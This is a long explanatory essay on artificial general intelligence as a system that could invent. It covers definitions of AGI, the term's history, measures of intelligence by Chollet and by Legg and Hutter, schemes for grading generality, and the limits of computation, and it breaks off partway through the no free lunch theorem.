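# Artificial general intelligence as an invention that produces other inventions

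## What does it mean to call AGI an invention that produces inventions?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can solve roughly the full range of problems that people can, including unfamiliar ones. A chess program isn't AGI, because it can't help with a leaking roof even if it can beat every human player. A person who plays chess can also find the cracked roof tile, learn from a neighbour how to replace it and, if the tiles keep cracking every winter, invent a tile that doesn't.

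Most inventions do one job. A roof tile keeps rain out, and a chess program plays chess. AGI would be an invention that produces inventions because people would build it and it, with a human's breadth of ability, could then devise new tiles, drugs, engines and computer programs. The British mathematician I. J. Good concluded in the 1960s that a sufficiently capable machine of this sort could be the last invention people need to make.

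### Narrow, general-purpose, general, superintelligent

Narrow AI is a system that people built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field that over 100 experts helped to produce, gives playing chess, ranking web search results and classifying animal species as examples. A narrow system can outperform all people at its intended task and still not be general. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists several such systems, including Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

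General-purpose AI refers to existing models that perform many kinds of task, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists evaluations of GPT-6 Astra in areas including reasoning, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. A householder can describe a leak to such a model and ask what to check first, which nobody can do with the chess computer Deep Blue. A model can be general-purpose without matching people at every task. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of the leading systems "jagged", meaning that the systems did very well on some hard tasks and failed at some that people find simple.

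There is no example of AGI that everyone accepts. A hypothetical one is a system that could learn roofing as well as a competent person does when given a roof to work on, and then learn tax law when given a dispute with the tax office. Definitions differ on how wide a range of tasks the system must handle and how well it must perform them. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024) describes AGI as having human-level capabilities across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as able to do most economically valuable work, at or above human level, in a wide range of domains. A system might meet one of these definitions but not the other.

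This looseness is part of why people disagree about whether AGI already exists. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. No empirical test is generally accepted.

Superintelligence is a system far better than people at virtually all intellectual work. The blog post *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Good called such a system an "ultraintelligent machine" and said it had to far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. An imaginary example is a machine that designs better roofs than the best architect, proves theorems that defeat the best mathematician, and outdoes the best people in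 every other field. Deep Blue was far better than nearly everyone at chess, but it was nowhere near superintelligent because superintelligence requires very high ability across a very wide range of work.

Whether a system counts as narrow or general can depend on its task scope, the set of problems over which people judge its ability. IBM lists AlphaFold, a family of Google DeepMind systems that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, among systems that excel at a single task. Bengio and colleagues class the third version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other work, such as finding the sites where small molecules bind to a protein. Both classifications seem defensible, since AlphaFold 3 is versatile within molecular biology but can't handle problems outside it.

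An AGI also might not have to climb the ladder. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, recalls that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A system that is general in this narrower sense could study photographs of the leak and draw a better tile, but someone else would have to fire the clay and find out whether the tile survives a frost.

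### Invention, discovery and bringing into use

An invention is a new and workable way of doing something, while a discovery is the finding of a fact that was already true. Suppose roof tiles crack because water soaks into the clay and freezes there. Finding that cause is a discovery, and a new tile that sheds the water before it can soak in is an invention if it works. A drawing of a tile that would still let the water in is not an invention. Bringing the working tile into wide use is a separate step that takes a factory, an acceptable price and roofers willing to install it, and many sound inventions never get that far.

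People often credit "AI" with invention, discovery and bringing inventions into use all at once, and AlphaFold shows how the three differ. Hassabis (2026), who heads the company that built it, describes its history in *From games to biology and beyond*. In 2020 his team invented AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape well enough that he considers a 50-year-old problem solved. The team then ran it on the roughly 200 million proteins known to science. The resulting structures are discoveries, so far as the predictions are right, because the proteins already had those shapes. Finally, the company brought the results into use by putting the structures in a free database, which more than 3 million researchers now use by Hassabis's count. AlphaFold itself invented nothing in this sequence. It is better described as a method of invention, a technique that people can use to make many further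 inventions.

It is harder to say how new something must be to count as an invention. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier system from the same company, beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol with the help of a move so odd that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. The move was a new way to win and it worked, so it could be called a small invention under the definition above. Hassabis thinks original invention by an AGI would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo found a new strategy in an existing game. His standard is stricter than the definition, which leaves open whether an inventor must also find the problem worth working on.

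### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that later users of the term have found is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of machines to build things molecule by molecule. He feared that such manufacturing, together with advanced AI, would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to manage.

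Gubrud's paper defines AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. People must also be able to use them in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence, from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems don't have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they can replace human brains in this work.

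In that paper, Gubrud already expected that human-equivalent AI could greatly speed up innovation if it took part in the early development of nanotechnology. He imagined a reasoning machine with direct access to robotic equipment for building and testing prototypes, and he noted that its owners could copy it without the twenty years it takes to educate a person. He also discussed the possibility that human-level AI systems would work as engineers to improve themselves.

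The phrase does not seem to have caught on from there. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes how it came back separately. Around 2002, Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

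One of the alternatives was "strong AI", which the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same thing. Goertzel objected that the term implied existing systems were weak, which seemed a needless insult to the people who had built a chess player as strong as Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used it for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one, which is a separate question from what the machine can do.

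According to Mitchell, some researchers in the late 1990s and early 2000s felt that their colleagues had put too much effort into mastering single tasks, such as games, and had lost sight of the field's original goal of building broadly capable machines. The new term "AGI" referred to that original goal. But Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that she took the term as a pejorative because it sorted researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. She added that many of the narrow projects later helped the whole field advance.

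### The idea in three steps

The claim that AGI would be an inventor rests on a short chain of reasoning:

1. Inventing is a kind of problem-solving. Somebody wants a result, such as a roof that survives the frost, no known method delivers it well enough, and the inventor finds one that does.
2. A system that solves problems of every kind can therefore invent, since the problems that inventors solve are among them.
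3. The machine itself is one of the things it could invent. Designing a better AI system is also a problem, and the better system could take up the same problem in its turn. The name for this process is recursive self-improvement.

An AGI would not have to solve literally "problems of every kind" to produce inventions, since people invent things without being able to solve every problem. A human range of abilities would be enough, as long as it included the abilities inventors use. That condition matters because most people never invent anything that others adopt.

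Several questions bear on whether inventing is just problem-solving. One is how an inventor differs from a tool for inventing, which depends on who chose the problem and who recognised the answer. Hassabis has high hopes for AGI, but even he describes it as potentially "the ultimate tool". Another is what would still limit invention if machines did all the thinking. For example, a new tile would still have to be tested through a real winter, and more reasoning wouldn't make that winter come sooner.

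The inference from general problem-solving to invention raises the largest group of questions. The first are how a general system differs from a narrow one and whether any system could solve arbitrary problems. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and even Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term, grants that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. The inference can also be tested in practice by looking at where today's systems fall between narrow and general and what they have invented. Even if the inference holds, a general system may not be needed, because people might get the inventions they want from a collection of narrow ones.

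Good's conclusion relies on the idea that the machine could be among its own inventions. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities would also be better at designing machines. It is open to question whether people would then have nothing left that they need to invent.

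## How does a general system differ from a narrow one?

The word "general" can describe a method, a trained system or a learner. Trial and error is a general method, because a roofer, a cook and a chemist can all use it. A handyman who tiles roofs, mends pipes and rewires lamps resembles a general trained system, since he can do many jobs without further training. An apprentice who doesn't know a trade yet but could learn any trade is a general learner.

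A system can have one kind of generality without another. A handyman who knows three trades may be very bad at learning a fourth, and a chemist who knows all about trial and error still can't tile a roof. The ability to learn seems to matter most for an inventor, because nobody can teach a solution that doesn't exist yet.

### From the General Problem Solver to language models

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described a program called the General Problem Solver in a 1959 report for the RAND Corporation. A user gave it descriptions of the current situation and the goal, along with a list of permitted steps. The program found a difference between the situation and the goal, then looked for a step that would reduce it. If it couldn't take that step yet, it set a smaller goal of making the step possible. This method is called means-ends analysis, and people use it all the time. For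 example, someone who wants to dry out a wet kitchen may need to replace a roof tile to stop a leak, but they can't reach the roof, so they fetch a ladder first.

The same program could prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. But a person first had to write each problem in symbols, including the steps the program could take and the differences that each step would reduce. For the leaking roof, somebody would have had to list the tile, the ladder and the step of replacing a tile, which would have meant solving most of the problem themselves. The program could then have combined the listed steps in an order that nobody had tried, but it could not have traced the leak to faulty clay unless somebody had listed the clay too.

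In 1976 Newell and Simon went further and proposed that a system that manipulates symbols has everything that general intelligent action requires. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) recounts two difficulties that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings saw in systems built on this idea. It is hard to translate the real world into accurate symbols quickly enough for the result to be useful, and it is hard to represent real-world processes in a form that a system can reason about. Neither difficulty arises in the Tower of Hanoi, because symbols describe the puzzle completely. With a roof, people had to do the part of the work that differs from one problem to the next, so a general method did not yield a general system.

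IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, although its method of looking ahead through moves works for other board games too. It examined possible moves and replies, scored the positions they led to, and chose the move with the best prospects. Its engineers supplied the knowledge of chess, and playing more chess would never have taught it draughts.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) describes Newell's 1973 observation that people use planning, evaluation, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning when they play chess. People assumed that a machine would need those general abilities to win, but Deep Blue won without most of them. Chollet's explanation is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A machine's skill at chess, by contrast,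 is evidence only that somebody built a good chess machine.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For each, it started with only the rules and no examples of human play. It played millions of games against itself and used the results to train a neural network to judge which moves were promising and who was likely to win.

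However, DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The chess network can't play Go, and its training didn't help the shogi network learn. The method worked for all three games, but each system it produced was about as narrow as Deep Blue.

In 2019, Chollet knew of no application of AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted it to other problems, including the search for quicker ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers), but its researchers first had to recast that search as a single-player game. AlphaZero finds good moves for itself, but people still have to turn the problem into something with exact rules and a score, which a problem like a leaking roof doesn't have. The General Problem Solver had a more severe form of this limitation.

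With a large language model, the trained system itself is general. Its developers train one neural network on an enormous amount of text, largely by having it predict what comes next. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, and the model can use the same weights to translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a computer program. The user describes the task in ordinary language. Nobody has to formalise it, as with the General Problem Solver, or train a new network for it, as with AlphaZero.

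Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because one model could handle many topics, tasks and languages and could learn a task from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) replied in *Position* that generality is crucial but must be paired with a standard of performance. If a model attempts mathematics but isn't reliably right, not enough of its breadth is usable.

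It is less obvious how well the finished model learns. If a user makes up a card game and explains the rules in a message, the model can play it sensibly. Its weights don't change when this happens, so although it looks like learning a new task, someone has to explain the game again in the next conversation unless the software around the model has saved notes.

### Chollet's measure: how efficiently a system learns

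Chollet argues that tests of skill can't show how intelligent a machine is, because its developers can increase its skill without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying practically unlimited training data. He gives the example of a lookup table that stores game situations with a good response to each, and handles any new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With enough entries, such a table could master any video game for which its developers could generate unlimited data, without understanding anything about games.

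OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, is a real example of a narrow system. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

Chollet therefore separates the learner from what it produces. He calls the learner the "intelligent system" and what it generates a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for one task. In AlphaZero's case, the training procedure is the learner and the finished chess network is a skill program. He attributes intelligence only to the learner. If an engineer works out a solution and writes it as code, Chollet regards the code as no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

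Intelligence, in his definition, is how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it went through and how much the tasks demanded beyond what it had practised. In simplified form, each task in the scope contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over all the courses of training that bring the system to the required skill, weighted by how likely each one is, and then over all the tasks. The terms have the following meanings:

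- Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task. Somebody measuring human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that have nothing to do with human life.
- Skill is the level of performance that counts as having solved the task.
- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contained before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system received during training, relative to the size of the solution.
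- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one combines the untrained system with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. It is zero if what worked in practice also works in the test.

Chollet measures all these shares by the length of computer programs. The size of a solution is the length of the shortest program that performs well enough at the task. Prior knowledge is the part of that length saved by starting from the untrained system instead of from nothing.

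Suppose two systems become equally good at a new board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. They would score the same in a tournament. To compare them using Chollet's formula, assume some invented numbers. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long, both systems start with 200 of those bits, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. Skill and value are also equal, so they can be left out.

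Each game provides 80 bits that the fast learner lacks, and it learns them all. After ten games it has the missing 800 bits, so its experience is 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. Its prior knowledge is 0.2, so the two add up to 1, and its score is 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5.

Each game also offers the slow learner about 80 useful bits, but it takes in hardly any of them, so the next game offers nearly the same 80 bits again, and Chollet's sum includes them each time. Over ten million games, the total is roughly 800 million bits, which makes the experience about 800,000 and the score about 0.0000006. By this measure, the fast learner is about 800,000 times as intelligent on this one task. The true gap would probably be wider, because practice covering ten million games leaves fewer surprises for the test and so lowers the generalisation difficulty.

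A third system could have 980 of the 1,000 bits written into it by its developer, so that it needs only one game to learn the last 20. Its prior knowledge and experience add up to 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, the same total as the fast learner's. But only 2% of the solution was missing at the start, so the generalisation difficulty can't exceed 0.02, and neither can the score. Excess data therefore lowers the score by raising the denominator, while built-in answers lower it by reducing the numerator.

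Nobody can calculate such scores for real systems, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing systems that start from similar knowledge, on the same tasks and up to the same level of skill. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark of small coloured-grid puzzles, for such comparisons.

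The formula is hard to apply to a finished language model because the result depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the whole training process, the vast training text counts as experience. If the learner is the finished model in one conversation, the same text counts as prior knowledge, and a model that learns an invented card game from one message scores well only to the extent that the game differs from the games in that text.

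*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to it. Efficient learning also doesn't always matter in practice. If a system designs a roof tile that doesn't crack, the tile keeps the rain out equally well whether the design took ten simulated winters or ten million. Chollet allows for this, since he thinks skill is the right measure when the task itself is the end goal. Efficient learning becomes important when trials are scarce or when nobody foresaw the task.

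Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation by how unfamiliar a situation a system can handle. A program trained on many labelled photographs shows local generalisation if it can tell cats from dogs in new ones. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would show broad generalisation, because it would have to cope with things its makers had not foreseen. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, the only example he could give was living things, especially humans. He does not think even humans could handle every possible task, so he ties generality to the scope of human experience.

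For the more demanding tests, he wants the situation to be new to both the system and its developer, who might otherwise have solved the problem and built in the answer. This condition matters for invention too. If the developers already knew how to make a frost-proof tile and had built that knowledge into the system, few people would credit the system with inventing the tile.

### Grading performance and breadth

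Chollet measures how a system learns, while most schemes for grading AI systems measure what a system can do. The best-known scheme is by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used it to answer Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. The group includes Shane Legg, who proposed the term AGI to Goertzel.

"Levels of AGI" arranges AI systems in a grid by generality and performance. A "narrow" system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a "general" one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels. Level 0 is for things that aren't AI, such as a calculator. Level 1, "emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2, "competent", means at least as good as the median adult who has the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. Level 3, "expert",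 starts at the 90th percentile of such people, and level 4, "exceptional" (originally "virtuoso"), starts at the 99th. Level 5, "superhuman", means better than everyone.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, and doing better on a few doesn't raise its rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding, but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models "emerging AGI" overall. They thought "competent AGI", which no public system had reached, best matched what many people had previously meant by AGI.

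The boundary between the narrow and general columns is hard to use because, as Scientific American pointed out, the paper doesn't specify which tasks to test, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match to help fill this gap. It also finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

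Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, regard the grid as a valuable starting point, but object that generality comes in degrees and is not something a system either has or lacks. They propose five levels, above a zero for systems that can't perform a task in any domain:

1. The system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the ability even to closely related ones. They put AlphaGo here.
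2. The system masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games. They put Waymo's self-driving cars here, because driving bundles many tasks together.
3. The system works successfully across several domains that call for different cognitive abilities. They put ChatGPT-3.5 here, and also Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it has tools such as a web browser.
4. The system works successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains.
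5. The system can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

Five levels of generality can show that a self-driving car is broader than a Go program and much narrower than a chatbot, which a choice between narrow and general can't. But a system's level depends on which part of it is being graded. AlphaZero's chess network belongs on level 1, since it can't play anything else. AlphaZero as a method produced masters of three board games, and board games are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's example for level 2. Both placements can be right as long as one says whether one is grading the network or the method.

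The third level is also very wide, ranging from a system that handles a few domains to one that falls just short of handling most of them. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at this level, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and carry out longer plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record those differences on separate scales for autonomy, for the impact a system can have on its environment, and for the complexity of its goals. They don't attach percentiles to "successfully" either. Their levels are therefore better than the grid for comparing breadth but worse for comparing skill.

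Applying both schemes to three kinds of system gives the following placements:

| System | Grid of Morris and colleagues | Levels of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| A modern chess engine | Narrow, superhuman | 1 |
| A protein-structure model such as AlphaFold | Narrow, superhuman | 1 for AlphaFold 2, arguably 2 for AlphaFold 3 |
| A current language-model agent | General, at least emerging | At least 3 |

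A good chess engine is easy to place because no person can beat it and it does nothing but play chess. Nobody can predict protein shapes by inspecting sequences nearly as well as AlphaFold 2 can, so there are hardly any skilled adults to rank it against. Level 2 suits AlphaFold 3's wider range within molecular biology, perhaps better than "single task" or "general-purpose" does.

A language-model agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to carry out a task over many steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on level 3, and models such as GPT-6 Astra are far more capable, so a current agent belongs on level 3 or higher. The best ones may or may not have reached "competent" on the grid or level 4 in breadth. Both depend on performance across most cognitive tasks, and there is no agreed list of those tasks. An agent's level may also depend on its equipment, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel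 note that adding tools or memory to the same underlying model can change its profile considerably.

### What the definitions of AGI require

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition focuses on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and that economic value offers a possible measure. They also see two weaknesses. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value. And a definition that depended on the value a system actually produced would miss one that could do valuable work but never gets to, for legal or ethical reasons for example.

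The charter sets a fairly high bar by requiring a system to outperform people. Sarma and colleagues model their definition on the charter but require only that a system work at or above human level. Morris and colleagues think the charter's threshold corresponds best to "exceptional AGI", two levels above "competent". Some definitions are stricter still. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, which is closer to superintelligence.

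According to leaked documents discussed in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft also tied AGI to a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan see this as a sign that AGI can be a contractual term as well as a technical one. The threshold would be a poor test of generality, because a company could in principle earn that much from a single narrow product.

Fletcher and Khan quote Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company, which describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. They object that definitions of this kind don't specify whether "humans" means the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random.

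That choice matters for invention. A system could match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and count as "competent AGI", without being an inventor, since most adults aren't inventors. OpenAI's definition comes closer to requiring invention, because companies pay people to do research and engineering. But it covers only "most" valuable work, which might not include inventing. Chollet's measure doesn't mention invention, although a system that learned unfamiliar tasks very efficiently would have one of the abilities inventors need.

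Hassabis's own standard, that a system invent a game as deep as Go, is stricter than his company's definition. He has also proposed a test that is about as demanding, in which a system would have to arrive at general relativity from what physicists knew before Einstein. An AGI that met Hassabis's standard would therefore be an inventor by definition, whereas one that met only the other definitions would still have to be tested for the ability to invent.

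| Definition | Task scope | Doing or learning | Must the system be able to invent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Doing, better than humans and with a high degree of autonomy | Not explicitly; research and engineering are part of valuable work, but "most" allows exceptions |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Both: performance at a stated level, and the ability to learn new skills | No |
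| Chollet | Tasks within the scope of human experience | Learning, judged by its efficiency | No, though the tasks should demand more than the system has practised |
| Hassabis | Most cognitive tasks, in Google DeepMind's wording | Doing, at least as well as humans | Yes, by his own standard; Google DeepMind's wording doesn't mention it |

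## Can any system solve arbitrary problems?

None of these definitions requires an AGI to solve every problem, and no system could. For invention, it matters which problems no system can solve and whether an inventor would need to solve them.

### Limits of computation

Some well-defined problems have no general method of solution. The best-known is the halting problem, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. The task is to work out, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

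No program can always tell whether another program will finish. Suppose a checker could. Someone could then use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. So when the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker is wrong about this program, which means a checker that is always right can't exist.

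The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable rules out a checker that can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, but people can still check particular programs. For example, a program that simulates a roof tile through fifty winters, one hour at a time, is certain to finish because it has a fixed number of hours to simulate. An AGI couldn't solve the halting problem, but as far as anyone knows, people can't either, and they have still invented a great deal.

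Other problems have a known solution that takes too long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle the General Problem Solver could solve, moving a stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Three discs take 7 moves, but 64 discs take about 18 billion billion, or about 585 years at a billion moves a second. A more intelligent player couldn't do it in fewer moves.

Even finding the solution to a planning problem can take too long. If a planner describes a building site by 100 facts that can each be true or false, there are about 10^30 possible situations. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the 1990s showing that such planning is intractable in the worst case, so no known method stays fast on the hardest examples as they grow. Planning can still work in practice. A roofer never considers most of those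 situations, because she knows that the ladder goes up before the tiles and that the colour of the front door doesn't matter.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Computability also limits attempts to measure intelligence over the widest possible range of problems. The best-known attempt is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

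An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

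The formula adds up the agent's success over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- Υ(π) (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any such history.
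- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
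- Σ means that one adds up the results for all the environments.

If the shortest description of one environment takes 10 bits and that of another takes 20, their weights are 1/1,024 and about 1/1,000,000, so success in the simpler environment counts 1,024 times as much.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights wouldn't add up to a finite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10 next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, and an agent that does the same will do better on average if simple environments carry more weight.

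An environment's complexity doesn't determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds. An environment's weight depends on the length of its description, not on how hard it is to do well there.

Deep Blue scores very low by this measure. It plays chess, a fairly complex environment, superbly but fails in simpler environments that any basic learner could handle. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a program that just keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. They were unsure how high people would score, since human brains largely specialise in handling information from human senses, and thought some learning algorithms might score almost as well as people.

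As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because K is not computable. To find the shortest description of an environment, one could run programs in order of length until one produces it, but some would never finish, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to tell which. A shorter program that is still running might turn out to be the answer. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that more computation can bring an estimate closer to the true value without ever establishing that value, and they propose a practical approximation.

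The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, isn't computable either, so nobody can build it. It would consider every environment in E that fits its experience so far, treat the simpler ones as more likely, and choose the action with the highest expected reward across all of them.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another computer lengthens a description by at most the size of a program that makes the new computer imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expect this size to be small for reasonable machines, but even ten extra bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

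The weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite number of environments account for nearly all of the total weight. An agent could fail in the infinitely many others with almost no loss in score. Even "universal" intelligence in this sense therefore falls well short of solving arbitrary problems.

### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if every problem counts equally, all search methods, including choosing at random, perform the same on average.

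Their theorem is about search among a finite number of options, each of which has one of a finite number of possible values. A "problem" is one complete assignment of values to options. The searcher looks at one option at a time, sees its value and uses what it has seen so far to choose the next. It never looks at the same option twice, and the theorem counts only looks, not the time spent thinking between them. In the notation of Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, the following holds for any two search methods a and b, any number of looks m, any scoring rule c and any score k:

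Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), summed over every possible problem f

Here Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that method a finds in its first m evaluations of problem f, and c turns that list into a score. The symbol δ is 1 if the score equals k and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the problems on which a method scores exactly k, and the two counts are always equal. If method a beats method b on some problems, b must beat a by the same total amount on the rest.

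The sum counts every possible problem once, which amounts to assuming that all problems are equally likely. The conclusion depends on this assumption, as an example with only three boxes shows.

Each box holds a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. The boxes could stand for a thin, a medium and a thick glaze on a roof tile, with a 1 if the tile survives the winter. There are eight arrangements, but 000 contains nothing to find, which leaves seven:

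| Arrangement | Looks needed from the left | Looks needed from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 11/7 | 11/7 |

Any other order gives the same average. In four of the seven arrangements, the first box opened holds a 1, whichever box it is. In two of the remaining three, the second box opened holds a 1, and the last arrangement takes a third look. The total is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 looks over seven arrangements, an average of about 1.57.

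Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version of the theorem that allows 000 to be left out. It holds for any set of equally likely problems that is "closed under permutation", meaning that swapping the boxes of any arrangement in the set gives an arrangement that is also in the set.

Now suppose that only 001, 011 and 111 occur. For the tiles, this would mean that the thick glaze always works, and that any glaze thicker than a working one also works. Searching from the right always takes 1 look. Searching from the left takes 3, 2 and 1 looks, an average of 2. The theorem no longer applies, because swapping the outer boxes of 001 gives 100, which never occurs.

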